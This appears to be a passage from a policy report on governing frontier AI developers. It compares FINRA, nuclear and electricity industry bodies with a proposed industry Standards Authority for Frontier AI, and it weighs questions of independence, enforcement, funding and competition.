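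The carmakers' problem outlasted the association. After Congress demanded much cleaner cars in 1970, the large American companies said they couldn't meet its deadline, but in 1972 Honda showed that its new engine could. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhausts better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the agreement. Legal minimums mattered in both cases, but so did whether any company had a reason to do better than the others.

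### Securities firms under FINRA and the SEC

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is the model Hassabis named. It writes rules for stockbrokers, licenses them, watches trading for manipulation and settles disputes, and member firms' fees pay for it, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. FINRA is a private non-profit, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it closely:

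1. FINRA drafts a rule and sends it to the SEC.
2. The SEC publishes the draft, invites comments and approves or rejects it. It can also change FINRA's rules itself.
3. FINRA inspects its members and can fine them, suspend them or expel them.
4. A firm that disagrees can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court.

Expulsion is a serious threat because the law generally requires brokerages that deal with the public to belong to FINRA. No company could respond to an unwelcome ruling by leaving and carrying on as before.

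FINRA's critics say it is too gentle with the firms that fund it. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, quotes its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, as saying that some large firms find an occasional fine of a few million dollars cheaper than obeying the rules. Kahn also cites a consulting firm's finding that FINRA labelled no brokerages as high-risk in the first year it had the power to, although at least 13 seemed to qualify. Labelling none is hard to defend, even though the consultants advise people in securities lawsuits and may be inclined to find fault.

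Public supervision doesn't guarantee success either. Bernard Madoff's brokerage belonged to FINRA and its predecessor, and the SEC received repeated warnings about him, but neither the industry bodies nor the SEC uncovered his enormous fraud before he confessed in 2008.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, note that public members outnumber industry members on FINRA's board. They doubt this majority is enough, since public members can develop conflicts of interest over time. They compare industry funding to the fees that credit-rating agencies took, before the 2008 financial crisis, from the companies whose bonds they rated. They propose paying for the rules with money from outside the industry and letting AI companies fund the shared testing equipment.

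A private body's legal position also depends on supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought a private organisation probably could not constitutionally use such power by itself. To keep models off the market, an AI industry body would probably need statutory authority and a government agency to review its decisions.

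Two federal agencies besides the SEC supervise private rule-makers under similar laws, one for futures traders and one for electricity companies, although Kahn writes that only the SEC has explicit authority over bodies of this kind. The electricity body may be the better guide for AI. Its reliability standards were still voluntary in August 2003, when a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. In 2005 Congress provided for mandatory standards, subject to a federal agency's approval, with penalties for breaking them.

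### What separates the successes from the failures

These cases suggest six conditions for an industry body that reduces danger:

| Condition | Evidence from other industries | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One company's accident hurts the others | Nuclear utilities feared a shared backlash and didn't compete for customers | Partly met: they share the backlash but compete fiercely |
| Companies can't stay outside | All the nuclear utilities joined INPO, and the law requires brokerages to join FINRA | Not met |
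| A public authority has both power and knowledge | The NRC could close Peach Bottom, but the FAA knew too little about MCAS | Not met in the United States, partly met in the EU |
| Checkers don't depend on the company they check | INPO borrows staff from other plants, while Boeing supervised its own checkers | Partly met |
| Each company remains free to do better than the rest | The carmakers allegedly agreed not to | Met so far, but at risk |
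| The body can measure safety | Crashes and emergency shutdowns are easy to count | Weakly met |

The small number of frontier developers makes some of this easier. Their chief executives could all meet in one room, where a bad grade in front of the others might embarrass them. But small numbers make confidentiality harder. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of hundreds of thousands, while six developers could often guess which of them had sent an anonymous report. An AI industry body would also depend more on each member's fees. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, but if three AI companies shared the costs of a new body equally, expelling one would cut the body's income by a third.

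AI also changes faster than anything these bodies oversee. An INPO visit every two years suits a reactor that will run for decades. The SEC can take up to 240 days to decide on a disputed FINRA rule, while OpenAI moved from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in about three months. Hassabis suggests updating AI tests quarterly at first. Nguyen and colleagues would certify a company's procedures and monitor them continuously, because a certificate for one version of a model soon goes out of date. That makes sense, but the existing government institutes are weakest at checking a company's procedures.

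The lack of an American regulator is the hardest problem, since the private bodies worked best when a regulator backed them. The EU AI Office could eventually back an industry body as the NRC backs INPO, at least for models on sale in Europe. It would first need enough technical knowledge to notice when the industry body was too lenient.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA inspection has produced information that was itself a national security asset, whereas tests of AI models soon will. A body with early access to every frontier model would also be an extremely attractive target for foreign spies. Nguyen and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance which results the public sees, which go only to the developer and which the government classifies. Without such an agreement, officials might classify far more than they need to.

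### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Hassabis published his plan on 14 July 2026. Under it, developers would volunteer their most powerful models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. This would apply to American and foreign companies, and to models with open or closed weights. Less capable models would be exempt. The board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. Developers would help design the tests at first, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret so that companies couldn't train their models to pass.

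The idea was popular at first. Kahn reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed it, that Altman and Musk called it thoughtful, and that even David Sacks, who usually opposes AI regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar body. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal, under which the SEC would have supervised the body.

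Hassabis hoped to have his proposed watchdog running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). But 李 reports that the executive order that would have created a public-private body stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic continued on their own. They had been discussing a standards body since before Amodei's essay of 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

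The body the companies are planning, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would mainly support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting accidents, spell out how developers should meet the safety promises they have already made, and accredit independent auditors. The companies have not decided whether it should also test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing, but some members of the planning group think CAISI has too few resources and want to add further tests. Nobody has settled how the new body and CAISI would divide the work.

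The companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of 4 December, none had confirmed a launch, and the authority's membership rules and enforcement powers were still unclear.

Even so, the plan has some merit. A common format for accident reports would make it easier to compare companies, and accreditation could keep out auditors who lack skill or independence. The companies can start on both without waiting for Congress. If the authority published its rules, a government could later adopt the good ones.

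Without a government agency above it, though, the authority would have little in common with FINRA. Nobody outside the industry would have to approve its rules or hear appeals, and no law would stop a company from leaving. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and scientific director of the safety organisation LawZero, criticised Hassabis's plan for being voluntary at first. According to Kahn, he accepted the practical case for that but said "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory system. Hassabis intended such a transition, but the later private plan has no obvious way to bring it about.

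Membership is another weakness. According to 李, the first assessments are not expected to cover Meta or many developers of open models, although the authority's standards could apply to them if their models became capable enough. The authority would set the benchmarks for deciding which models meet that threshold, so its founders would have a say in which of their competitors must bear the cost of testing. Some people in the industry also fear that open-source developers will struggle to have their views heard. A board with a majority from outside the founding companies would help, particularly if it made the final decision on these benchmarks.

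The choice of leaders will show how much independence the founders want. Candidates discussed for the top posts have included former White House advisers from both parties and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who according to 李 sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. The planners had not approached everyone on the list, and some may no longer be under consideration. Barnes and Christiano know the subject very well, but METR might need the authority's accreditation and OpenAI would have to follow its standards, so either adviser would have to stay out of some of the authority's most important decisions.

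The lesson from the carmakers applies most directly to the pace of development. Hassabis wrote that his proposed body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if necessary. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI has since called for common standards requiring developers to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI suggested defining the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and published its own progress on that measure despite the information's commercial value.

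A shared threshold could protect a careful company from losing customers to a careless one. But if the three founders set it themselves, they could also use it to avoid competing, and outsiders would struggle to tell which purpose it served. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". A public authority could reduce this risk by setting the thresholds itself after hearing from the companies, and by leaving every developer free to adopt stronger safeguards sooner.

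Other critics object to self-regulation altogether. Stan reports that Bill Gates has said it isn't enough for AI. According to 李, someone involved in the Frontier Model Forum's work told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worries by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. The forum already had a mandate to work on safety standards, so the founders need to explain what the authority could make a company do that the forum couldn't.

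Nguyen and colleagues propose one practical way to give the body some power before any law passes. Companies would sign multi-year agreements that link the money they give the body to access to their models, including models they use only internally, so that a company could not quietly withdraw one while continuing to provide the other. Such a contract is weaker than a legal duty, but it would make it harder for companies to cut the body's funding or ignore it after its first unwelcome report.

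The authority may already be late in accrediting auditors, one of its main tasks. The companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, CNA reports. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic will therefore probably choose their auditors before the authority can accredit any. If the authority then applies a demanding standard, it may have to reject an auditor that one of its founders has just hired.
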